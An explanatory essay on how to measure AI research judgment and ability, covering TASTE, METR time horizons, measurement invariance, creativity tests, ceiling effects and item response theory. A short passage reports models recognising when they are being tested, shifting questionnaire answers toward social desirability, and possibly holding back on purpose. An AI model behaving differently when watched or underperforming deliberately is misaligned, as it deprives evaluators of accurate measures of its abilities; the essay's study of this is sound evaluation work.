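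The low agreement before discussion may therefore mean that safety researchers share little judgment, or only that six minutes is too short to reveal what they share. An evaluator could test this by giving some researchers a whole day per proposal and checking whether they agree more. The models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per judgment and had nobody to discuss it with, so TASTE compares quick opinions that models formed alone with quick opinions that people had revised after discussion.

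The proposals may also have been too alike, since Opus 4.6 wrote all of them using the same scaffold. Researchers might agree much more often when comparing an excellent proposal with a hopeless one, just as NeurIPS committees agreed more about which papers to reject than about which to accept.

More time and more varied proposals would make the answer key more reliable, but it would still record only what experts like. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A model can also gain points without judgment. When Baig and colleagues supplied examples of past preferences, models often checked which techniques a particular researcher tended to favour. In Frederiksen and Ward's test, by contrast, students had to say what was wrong with a proposal, and other people can check a stated flaw.

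Agreement is a reasonable target for the narrower purpose of giving the feedback a laboratory's own staff would have given. A model used this way has to predict the staff's preferences, including the mistaken ones. TASTE tests this ability better than it tests whether a model can tell which research will succeed.

### Counting citations

Citations show which ideas other researchers went on to use, without the need to collect opinions. In one small test, the developers selected 38 papers from early 2024 about using reinforcement learning to improve language models, and ranked them by how quickly they gathered citations over their first 15 months. A model then read a description of each paper's central idea, without its results, and chose between the papers two at a time. The developers could then compare the ranking produced by these choices with the citation ranking.

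Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all from 2025, did about equally badly, even when instructed to consider only citations. Gemini's ranking correlated 0.525 with the real one when it could read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often reveal how well the idea worked. The test could also easily have missed a weak ability, because with 38 papers a correlation must reach about 0.32 to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

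The developers considered citation speed a flawed measure. A paper may attract citations because a famous laboratory wrote it, or because it is a convenient baseline to beat. They also left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, so the test didn't measure whether models could tell a useful idea from one that nobody took up.

Citation counts can also differ from expert judgment. Among papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with later citations, so a model could match the reviewers perfectly and still fail a citation test. Waiting 15 months for citations also means that newer models may have been trained on the papers.

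### Running the candidates

When research has a measurable goal, a tester can run several ideas and see which does best. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) built this kind of choice between ideas into a research agent. An agent can write a new training program quickly, but running it may take hours, so it has to guess which programs are worth running.

At each step, the agent writes 15 altered versions of its best program so far. Given the earlier programs and their scores, a language model compares the new versions in pairs in a knockout tournament. The agent runs only the version left after 14 comparisons. In a variant of the method, the model can run small pilot experiments before it chooses. Foster and colleagues used an ordinary language model as the preference model, putting the earlier results in its prompt rather than training it on them.

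They tried the method on 20 machine-learning tasks, with ten runs per task, each lasting 24 hours on one graphics processor. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst result from any agent and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose between versions | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| By reasoning about them | 0.711 |
| By reasoning and pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| By running all of them, without counting the extra time | 0.748 |
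| By running all of them and looking at the hidden test scores | 0.759 |

Reasoning alone achieved 42 per cent of the gain from running everything (0.027 of 0.064), and adding pilot experiments raised this to 70 per cent. Both methods took about 15 hours to reach the score that random choice reached in 24. The value of the pilots suggests that much of research judgment lies in knowing what to try quickly before committing, and TASTE doesn't allow such trials.

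However, better judgment could have improved scores only slightly on these tasks. Even knowing every version's score in advance would have raised the average by only 0.064, perhaps because one model wrote all 15 versions and they resembled each other. The test also fixes the goal, so a preference model can do well by picking promising ways to reduce a program's error without having to judge whether that error is worth reducing.

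Choosing the version that scores highest at first can also mean rejecting an idea that would have done better after more work. For a separate test, Foster and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier runs and counted as better the program that eventually led to the higher score, including scores from later versions built on it. This gives credit to programs that scored poorly at first but led to better versions. But as they point out, the earlier agents had mostly built on programs that scored well early, so the others had fewer chances to be improved. The same bias affects any test whose correct answers come from past research, because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have found.

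### Ideas before and after execution

Assigning ideas to researchers at random avoids that problem. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas about language technology from either experts or an AI system. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out one idea and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

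In an earlier study, experts who read the ideas on paper rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones. After execution, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall score. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

One possible reason is selection. The AI system generated many ideas and kept those it ranked highest, which favours ideas that merely look good. Suppose half the variance in grades on paper reflects how good an idea is and half reflects how well it reads. If both follow bell curves, an idea graded two points above the mean is, on average, only one point better than the mean. The more candidates a system generates, the more extreme the winner's grade becomes, and the further it is likely to fall once the idea is tested. An expert who proposes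 a single idea appears to have done less of this selection.

The result is a serious problem for tests that grade ideas on paper, because the grading error favoured the AI. If execution had lowered every score by one point, the grades on paper would still have put the ideas in the right order. As it was, a test that stopped at that stage would have shown an AI advantage that didn't last. One model wrote all of TASTE's proposals, so it avoids comparing human and AI ideas, but nobody has carried out the proposals to see whether the researchers preferred the right ones.

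Doing so would be expensive. At $150 an hour, 43 projects of 100 hours each would cost $645,000, and running the 50 proposals in TASTE's final pairs the same way would cost $750,000. AI agents could do the work for much less, but a bad result may be due more to the agent than to the idea. In ResearchGym, an agent implemented a good idea and still scored below the baseline. Paying human researchers to carry out a few dozen proposals would be a better use of money than collecting thousands more opinions about proposals that nobody will try.

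### METR's judgment tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested judgment by having models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Designing a good evaluation requires noticing something worth measuring that existing tests miss, then finding a way to measure it. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's staff found none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America also reports progress on the design task over the past year. METR rated the models of a year ago "clearly below the bar" and rates Opus 5.5 and other recent models "borderline above the bar". Both reports can be true if a design can meet the bar without being useful. METR might not spend money on a competent design, for example if it measures something METR already knows.

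Counting useful designs gives zero for both years, which hides the improvement. The verdicts relative to the bar show the improvement but could lead a reader to think that METR had found a useful design. Neither summary gives a rate of progress like the one METR estimates for time horizons, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for tasks that are hard to check.

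Designing an evaluation also involves choosing both a question and a method, and models may be much better at one than the other. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. This fits with Opus 5.5's good result on TasteVal, where the problems were set in advance. A published scholar's questions are a high standard, though, because they survived years of selection by the scholar and by journals.

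In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from its own employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Poor judgment may not fully explain that gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of multi-hour research tasks overall and 79 per cent of those that involved checking on training runs, which takes some judgment. Yet they failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. Since some of their worst results were in engineering, a low score on real work isn't enough to show that a model has poor research judgment.

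## Whether one test measures the same thing in people and in AI agents

A person and an AI agent can get the same score on a research test without being equally good at research, because their mixes of strengths differ. An engineer who was good at checking training runs but failed most complex inference tasks would be unusual. Such mixes are normal in AI agents, whose abilities METR describes as "jagged" compared with people's.

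Comparing their scores requires measurement invariance, meaning that the tasks relate to the ability in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025), which argues that AI needs tests of its own, applies the idea to people and language models. The usual statistical model is:

score on a task = a + b × ability + noise

If ability is scaled so that the human average is zero, a is an average person's expected score, and b is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. When b is the same for people and AI agents, the task has metric invariance, a weak form of invariance. When a is also the same, the task has scalar invariance, which *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) treats as the minimum for comparing groups. Strict invariance also requires equal noise.

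Suppose a person of average ability scores 50 on a script-timing task, and each standard deviation of ability adds 10 points. Agents gain the same 10 points per standard deviation, but an agent of average human ability scores 70 because its developers trained it on similar scripts. If a person and an agent both score 70, the person is two standard deviations more able. The task still allows a fair comparison between two people or between two agents.

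Some of the clearest failures of invariance come from questionnaires. Many include reversed statements, so someone who agrees with a statement should disagree with its reverse. *GYROval* (2026) reports that correlations between scores on the two kinds of statement range from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. The models seem to have agreed or disagreed regardless of content. This shows that a test that works on people can measure something else in models. It doesn't show that research tests fail in the same way, because a research task has no reversed version.

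Researchers disagree about how much invariance to require. The political scientist Christian Welzel argues that his index of people's values doesn't need strict invariance, and Sokolov found that the index isn't invariant even between human cultures. An evaluator who only wants faster scripts doesn't need invariance, because the faster script is the goal. A lack of invariance becomes a problem when someone uses the score as evidence about other work.

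### A tie between opposites

Suppose a test has 20 tasks. In ten, the entrant speeds up code, and in the other ten, the entrant finds out why an experiment gave a strange result. If a person solved every diagnosis task and no speed-up task, and an agent did the reverse, both would score 50 per cent. With 15 speed-up tasks and five diagnosis tasks, the agent would score 75 per cent and the person 25 per cent.

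Few people are very strong in one skill and very weak in another, because human abilities tend to correlate. If two skills correlate 0.5, someone two standard deviations above average in one will typically be one standard deviation above average in the other. A short test can therefore give evidence about skills it leaves out. This doesn't always work even in people (two of Frederiksen and Ward's quality scores correlated only 0.06), and a correlation found in people may not exist in agents.

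Some intelligence tests ask people to repeat a string of digits. Working memory limits a lot of human reasoning, so people who remember more digits also tend to reason better. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Creativity of Large Language Models* that working memory doesn't limit machines in this way. A simple program can repeat a million digits without doing any reasoning.

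### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's time horizon compares AI models with people by how long people need for each task. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025) questions whether time measures difficulty in any general sense. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. A longer time horizon also doesn't seem to describe what was special about Isaac Newton. One commenter replied that AI has different bottlenecks from people, so a good measure of AI need not describe people well. The reply is fair, but it also gives a reason to distrust measures developed on people when they are applied to AI.

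The essay also argues that developers can train models to meet known criteria for success, so progress on tasks with such criteria may reveal little about when AI will be able to do tasks whose criteria nobody knows yet.

METR's defence is that human time works in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the logarithm of human time explained about 83 per cent of the variation between tasks in models' average success rate. This is a correlation of 0.91 in magnitude, compared with an average of 0.73 between one model's results and another's. The comparison somewhat favours human time, because averaging over models removes much of the noise in each one's results. The tasks also ranged from about a second to about 30 hours, and a high correlation is easier to get over such a wide range. Fithian found that task length made little difference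 between 2 and 30 minutes.

One exception is SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on it, even though price should roughly track an engineer's hours. In a January 2026 note for METR, Kwa admitted to not knowing why.

In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein said METR wanted a measure that didn't depend mainly on expertise, which other benchmarks already test. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do it as quickly as other people multiply two-digit numbers, although the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein agreed that this was an open question and said METR had not tried every alternative.

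A task's messiness also affects how well models do, apart from its length. Kwa and colleagues gave each of their longer tasks one point for each of 16 "messy" features it had, such as an unfamiliar situation or a limited resource. Each point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length predicted. The average task had 3.2 points and none had more than 8, but the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Models were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others, which supports METR's trend. But none of the tasks was as messy as real research, so the data can't show how far below the trend performance on research would fall.

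The time people take to do a task can predict whether a model completes it, even if the model works in a completely different way. This correlation therefore supports using human time to rank tasks by difficulty, but it doesn't show that a model with an eight-hour horizon has the other abilities of a person who can do eight-hour tasks.

### Creativity tests given to language models

Researchers have often given language models creativity tests designed for people. Among the studies that *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reviews, some found that people scored higher, some found that models did, and at least one found a tie. Schapiro and colleagues examined whether the scores predict anything about the models by comparing 54 models' scores with their results on six benchmarks of creative writing, output diversity and scientific ideas.

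Three of the four tests use semantic distance, which a program calculates from how differently people use two words in a large body of text. In the Divergent Association Task, the model names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and the score is the average distance between them. The conditional version adds a cue word, such as "rock", that the nouns must relate to. In the Parallel Association Chain Evaluation, the model writes chains of 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The fourth test, the Remote Associates Test, is scored against an answer key.

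| Test | Creative writing | Creative writing, controlling for general ability | Output diversity | Scientific ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergent Association Task | 0.51 to 0.71 | 0.05 to 0.49 | −0.21 to 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Conditional version | −0.04 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.43 | 0.25 to 0.63 | 0.02 |
| Association chains | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.11 to 0.21 | −0.23 to −0.20 | 0.32 |
| Remote Associates Test | 0.50 to 0.76 | −0.04 to 0.07 | −0.55 to −0.30 | 0.20 |

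The third column matters because one of the writing benchmarks correlated 0.98 with the models' general ability, so almost any measure of a model's quality would predict it. The association chains were the best predictor of writing only before Schapiro and colleagues controlled for general ability. With that control, the Divergent Association Task held up better on two of the three writing benchmarks. Schapiro and colleagues call the conditional version of the task the best predictor of output diversity, but neither of its correlations with diversity was statistically significant. No test significantly predicted scientific ideas.

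Abilities may also correlate differently in models than in people. Intelligence and divergent thinking have a weak positive correlation in people, but general ability in models correlated negatively with both benchmarks of output diversity (−0.67 and −0.27). This contrast is only suggestive, because the benchmarks compare a model's repeated answers to the same prompt, which isn't quite what a person does when listing uses for a brick.

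A machine can score high on the Divergent Association Task without being creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026), which introduced the conditional version, found that language models scored lower on the original task than two baselines with no creative ability.

Schapiro and colleagues proposed the Divergent Remote Association Test, which requires answers to be both relevant and varied. A model is given four scientific terms, such as "heartbeat", "oscillator", "pipeline" and "topology", and must name ten very different nouns that could apply to all of them as metaphors. A noun counts if it is closer to at least one of the terms than 90 per cent of random nouns are. The score is the average distance between the nouns that count, or zero if fewer than three do.

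Scores on this test correlated 0.57 with the quality of scientific ideas, and 0.50 after controlling for general ability. These correlations are promising but come from only 21 models, so the 95 per cent interval for the first runs from about 0.18 to 0.80. The correlation was only 0.24 when the four words came from a general vocabulary instead of a scientific one. AI judges also rated the ideas, and the test predicted their ratings of clarity (0.71) much better than their ratings of feasibility (0.23). The abstract of the study's conference version, *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, doesn't mention the new test and concludes that predicting scientific ideas will take "novel tests".

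### What tilts the comparison

Training on similar tasks favours agents, because no human tester has practised on that scale. The choice of tasks can instead favour people. According to Kwa, benchmark developers mostly pick tasks that current models can't do yet, and some have deliberately kept the questions that the best models got wrong. The tasks weren't also selected for what people get wrong, so people look better by comparison.

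Leaked answers also favour agents, so METR keeps most of its tasks private. An evaluator who suspects a leak could change the details of a task without making it harder. If the agent's score falls and people's scores don't, the agent had probably memorized the original answer.

The effect of a model recognising that it is being tested is harder to predict. METR's *Measuring alignment eval tells* (November 2026) covers 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like a trap. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models that detect a test shift their answers on personality questionnaires by up to 1.2 standard deviations towards what is socially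 desirable. Recognition could similarly raise scores on integrity tasks, such as the one in which a supervisor asks for a false accuracy figure. It need not bias the comparison on a test of ability, since people also know they are being tested, but a model that deliberately held back would look less able than it is.

Agents look better when they are compared with people who don't know the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to fix problems in METR's software. Suppose a contractor needs ten hours for a job that a staff member does in one. An agent with an even chance of finishing that job has a time horizon of ten hours if METR timed the contractor, but only one hour if it timed the staff member. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, though METR tried only five such problems.

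Poor incentives have the same effect. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, but Rein said that some people got bored, and that bonuses for success can tempt people to drop a hard task for one they expect to finish. A forum post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, estimates how much this could matter. It uses a different kind of horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls below people's. Claude Opus 4.5 had roughly caught up with METR's human testers, so its horizon was the 444 billion minutes in the title, or about 845,000 years. If well-motivated people did twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date at which AI reaches human level would move only from early to late 2026.

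### What a human baseline should report

Readers can judge these biases only if evaluators describe their human testers. In 2025 Wei and colleagues published a checklist for human baselines, one of more than 40 guides to AI evaluation that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, asks evaluators to state:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them
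- the conditions of the test, including the resources people could use
- people's results, in the same statistic as the model's or with a reason for using another
- any differences between the human test and the AI test
- if there is no human baseline, why not, and what to compare the model's score with instead.

For a research test, evaluators should also report the time limit, the pay and how many people gave up. Publishing results for each task would let readers see when people and AI agents have the same overall score but opposite strengths.

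Few benchmarks come close to this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit.

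## Ceiling effects

Even a well-described human baseline stops being useful once agents can do nearly every task on a test. Their scores bunch together at the top of the scale, so testers can no longer tell the agents apart. Psychologists call this a ceiling effect.

Suppose one agent succeeds on 95 per cent of tasks of a certain kind and another on 99 per cent. On a test of 20 such tasks, their expected scores are 19 and 19.8. This gap of 0.8 is smaller than the standard error of the weaker agent's score alone, which is √(20 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 0.97. The better agent will score higher only about 57 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 144 tasks to make the expected gap twice its standard error.

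Two agents that succeed on 95 and 99 per cent of tasks have similar scores, but their odds of success are 19 to 1 and 99 to 1, about a fivefold difference. If a project consists of 50 such tasks and any failure ruins it, the first agent will complete it 8 per cent of the time and the second 61 per cent.

Faults in the test also matter more when success rates are close to 100 per cent. If the scoring program wrongly fails every answer on 3 per cent of tasks, the success rates fall to about 92 and 96 per cent, and the fivefold difference in odds shrinks to about twofold. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent time horizon partly because it would be sensitive to broken tasks. Estimating it would also require many more very short tasks, for which reliable human times are hard to get.

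### Which tasks carry information

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for ability and school tests, puts test-takers and tasks on the same scale. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and P is the probability of success. When θ equals b, P is one half. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every task.

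In this model, the information a task gives about θ is P(1 − P). The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all the tasks.

| Chance of success on each task | Information per task | Standard error of ability after 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 1.03 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 2.25 |

A task gives the most information about someone who has an even chance of solving it, because the result is then hardest to predict. It gives about a twenty-fifth as much information about an agent with a 99 per cent chance.

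Harder tasks would separate the two agents easily. If the weaker agent succeeds on 30 per cent of a new set and the stronger one still has about five times the odds of success, the stronger one will succeed on 69 per cent. About a dozen of these tasks will then distinguish the agents as well as 144 easy ones. This calculation fails if the harder tasks need a different skill, because the agent that was better at the easy tasks may not be better at the hard ones.

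METR's time-horizon curve has the same form as the Rasch model, except that it uses the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty and the slope can vary between agents. The most informative tasks for an agent are therefore those about as long as its horizon. Running an agent several times on the same tasks is a poor substitute for such tasks. Fithian calculated that about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures if the runs were independent, but 83 per cent were.

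### When the test-takers are too alike

A test can also look uninformative because the people who took it differ too little. This problem, called range restriction, lowered the correlations in studies of job applicants.

Suppose test scores have a correlation of R with research output among all applicants to a university, and both have a standard deviation of one. The university admits a group whose scores have a standard deviation of u. If the same straight line relates scores to output in this group, scores now account for a variance of R²u² in output. The variance they don't account for is still 1 − R², so the total is 1 + R²(u² − 1), and the correlation becomes:

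r = Ru / √(1 + R²(u² − 1))

With R = 0.5 and u = 0.5, r is 0.25/√0.8125, or about 0.28. The share of variance explained falls from 25 per cent to 8 per cent, although neither the test nor its relation to research has changed.

This formula is central to the dispute over whether the GRE predicts research output. In 2001, Kuncel, Hezlett and Ones pooled studies of more than 82,000 graduate students. After correcting for range restriction, they found that research productivity had a correlation of roughly 0.1 with the verbal and quantitative tests and 0.2 with the subject tests. In 2017, Moneta-Koehler and colleagues studied 683 biomedical students at Vanderbilt University and found that GRE scores did not help predict who published more first-author papers.

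The two results are compatible. If the correlation among applicants is 0.11, and scores among enrolled students are three-quarters as spread out, the correlation among those students will be about 0.08. A study of 683 people would fail to detect a correlation that small about four times in ten. Admissions committees may lower the correlation further by accepting applicants with low scores only when they have other strengths, such as previous research. The 0.08 estimate doesn't account for this.

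Range restriction can therefore explain why a university finds no relation between GRE scores and research productivity among its own students, so a null result there doesn't prove that the scores are irrelevant, as critics of the test claim. But the critics are right that the scores predict productivity poorly, since a correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance.

Evaluators run into the same problem when they compare only the newest AI models. Suppose a benchmark correlates 0.9 with usefulness in research across all models, but scores for the newest ones are a quarter as spread out. The correlation among the newest models will be about 0.46, so the one with the highest score often won't be the most useful.

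### Differences within the top 1 per cent

Very able 12- and 13-year-olds tend to score near the top of tests for their own age. To avoid this ceiling, the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley founded at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, gave them the SAT, a college admissions test for students about four years older. The top 1 per cent of the age group scored about 390 or higher on the mathematics section, which is scored from 200 to 800. This left a range of about 400 points to distinguish children who would have had similar scores on a school test.

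In 2008, Park, Lubinski and Benbow reported on 1,586 participants from the top 1 per cent, whom the study had followed for more than 25 years. Participants with higher scores by age 13 were more likely to go on to have at least one patent or scientific publication. This held separately for people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, so longer education alone does not explain the difference.

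Makel and colleagues found similar results in 2016 for 259 people whom Duke University had identified in the same way, with scores in about the top 1 in 10,000. Of this group, 37 per cent had doctorates and 9 per cent held patents by age 40. Roughly 1 per cent of Americans hold a patent.

These findings count against the idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. A test with a low ceiling can make it look as if there is a threshold, because it gives the same score to people who go on to achieve different things. A small sample can have the same effect. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 1 per cent has only 31 per cent of the full population's spread, which reduces a correlation of 0.5 between scores and later achievement to about 0.18. A study of 50 such people would usually fail to detect a correlation that small.

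The follow-ups don't show how much of the later success was due to ability. A child who scored high at 13 could also get faster courses, summer programmes and attention from teachers. Two people with doctorates may have studied at very different universities. Most participants in the Duke group never held a patent, so even an excellent score is a poor predictor of what one person will achieve.

### How METR's suite filled up

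METR raised the ceiling of its task suite in January 2026. According to METR, the new suite had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. The new tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thought the difficulty of the new tasks was probably distributed a little differently from that of the old ones.

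Opus 4.6 came out within weeks. By Cotra's count, it solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once in about six attempts, and solved four of them every time. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a modelling mistake and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Because there were so few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do, METR had little evidence for an upper limit, which a company needs to rule out a dangerous ability.

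Cotra considers the wide interval an advantage of time horizons. When an agent gets nearly everything right, the interval around its time horizon widens, which better reflects how little the test can show. A percentage score can look precise in the same situation because its interval narrows.

Near the edge of the suite, the estimate also depends heavily on how the analyst fits the curve. Alexander Barry tried various alternatives for METR in March 2026:

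| Change to the analysis | 50 per cent horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in human times | About 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, a better record produces a shorter horizon, which looks absurd. This happens because Opus 4.6 failed some very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve. A flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length, and there are no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, so the 50 per cent horizon falls while the 80 per cent horizon almost doubles.

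The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a few public RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry suspected the drop simply showed how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The correction for human times is the most uncertain. Barry estimated that 80 per cent of individual timings were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had guesses for the rest. Some of the longest recorded times are probably too long by chance, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

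Most of Barry's alternatives lowered the estimate but stayed inside the published interval. Combining the private tasks with the correction for human times gave an estimate of a little over five hours, near the bottom of the interval. The data therefore support a horizon of at least about five hours for Opus 4.6 much better than they support one of 12 hours. In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours with this suite were unreliable.

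### Harder and longer tasks

The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's November 2026 update added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite.

Human baselines make long tasks expensive. If two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, they will work for 3,200 hours, which costs $480,000 at $150 an hour. If half the attempts fail and METR needs two successes per task, the cost doubles. Each time agents' time horizons double, evaluators need tasks that are twice as long, and timing a person on each one costs twice as much. Cotra put the doubling time during 2025 at about three and a half months, so a suite that takes a year to build could be too easy for agents before it is ready. Estimating how long tasks take is much cheaper than timing people, but it brings back the errors that Barry found.

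A longer task isn't always a harder one. In an example Cotra takes from Tom Cunningham, one person might need ten hours to count how often *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse, but three hundred people with a page each could do it in about a minute. METR avoids tasks that split up so easily, but Cotra thinks avoiding them becomes difficult beyond a few weeks of work, because most long software projects consist of shorter ones. An agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of almost any length if other agents can divide up the work. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

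Cunningham has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need. This would stop easily divided work from counting as difficult, but timing a whole team would cost even more than timing one person.

Evaluators could instead choose tasks that are difficult but short, and estimate ability with item response theory alone. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses item response theory without human completion times, so it can combine many benchmarks, but as Fithian points out, its numbers are harder to interpret than hours.

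### Scores without a maximum

Another remedy is to use a task on which an agent can always do better. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants race to train a small model to a fixed standard. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

A score like this keeps information that a pass mark would lose. When METR (2026) started agents from one of the 2026 records, Claude Opus 4.8 improved the record by about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 by about 1 per cent. With a pass mark of 2 per cent, both would have failed, along with the older models that made no improvement.

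Prime Intellect used a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The starting program needed 3,290 steps and the best human program needed 2,600. Fable 5 reduced the count to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent. Part of Fable 5's lead came from extra time, since it reached its best result after 8.7 days and Opus 5 after 2.9. After one day, Fable 5 had closed 41 per cent of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36 per cent.

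The size of an improvement is a poor guide to the quality of the research behind it. METR (2026) sorted the speedrun's records by how non-obvious the idea was:

| Depth | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | New research that others adopt widely | Muon, a method of updating a model's weights that larger models now use |
| Deep | A novel idea, or a surprising use of one from another field | A new way of giving the model information about pairs of tokens |
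| Moderate | An adaptation that takes expertise | Changing the amount of data per step in three phases |
| Shallow | A new library or setting | Upgrading the PyTorch software |

Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs multiplied that speed-up by only about 1.5. Ranking contributions only by time saved would put the adoption of a newly released software library above most of the original ideas.

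Four of the records credited AI agents, and METR rated none of them above moderate. This is weak evidence that agents lack deep ideas. If a quarter of human records were deep, four chosen at random would include no deep ones 32 per cent of the time. METR thought the four looked much like recent human contributions. People also shared the credit for each of the four, and nobody disclosed how many attempts had failed. One agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting for months, which the human contestants had missed.

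The depth ratings also have a ceiling problem. An idea must be widely adopted to count as a breakthrough, which takes time, so a recent idea can't yet qualify however good it is. The ratings also depend on the judgment of one METR researcher, working with an AI model.

In METR's own runs, the speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them combinations of a few settings. It also rebuilt the code that loads the data, the change the maintainer liked best. Unlike the time saved by each change, depth ratings can record the difference between adjusting settings and rebuilding code.

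A score with no set maximum can still have a practical ceiling. Training time can't fall below zero, and as the remaining gains shrink, they become hard to distinguish from random variation between runs. For each reported improvement, METR reran the program at least 40 times. Many of the agents' individual changes produced gains of only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, so evaluators will need more and more computing to tell whether later agents have made any progress.

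### Unsolved problems

When a test uses unsolved problems, the test writer's ability doesn't set a ceiling, and an agent can't have memorised the answers. Solutions to some of these problems are also easy to check. For example, a program can verify a formal proof of a conjecture even if nobody knew beforehand whether the conjecture was true.

But a test of unsolved problems can easily have the opposite fault, a floor effect. In the Rasch model, a task that an agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving gives just as little information about its ability as one it has a 99 per cent chance of solving. Two agents with success rates of 1 and 5 per cent will solve an average of 0.2 and 1 out of 20 problems, a gap as small as the one between 19.8 and 19. *Into the Unknown* had roughly this result. All nine agents scored zero on the full standard, and only the separate integrity check distinguished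 them.

A single success can still be very informative, because it shows that the agent can do something people hadn't managed. How informative it is depends on how hard people had tried. A conjecture may be open because generations of mathematicians failed to prove it or because only a few people have tried.

Each problem also goes out of date once somebody publishes a solution, as the personas question did, so evaluators would have to give each new problem simultaneously to all the models they want to compare. Comparisons with people would be unfair too, because the problems were listed only because everyone who tried them had failed. Benchmarks built from tasks that current models fail have the opposite bias and make people look better.

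### Whether any scale has equal units

Some critics think there is a more basic problem than ceilings, which is that no scale of AI ability has equal units. A ten-point gain may reflect a small improvement in ability at one end of a benchmark and a huge one at the other. If they are right, scores can show which agent is better, but not how much better it is or whether progress is speeding up.

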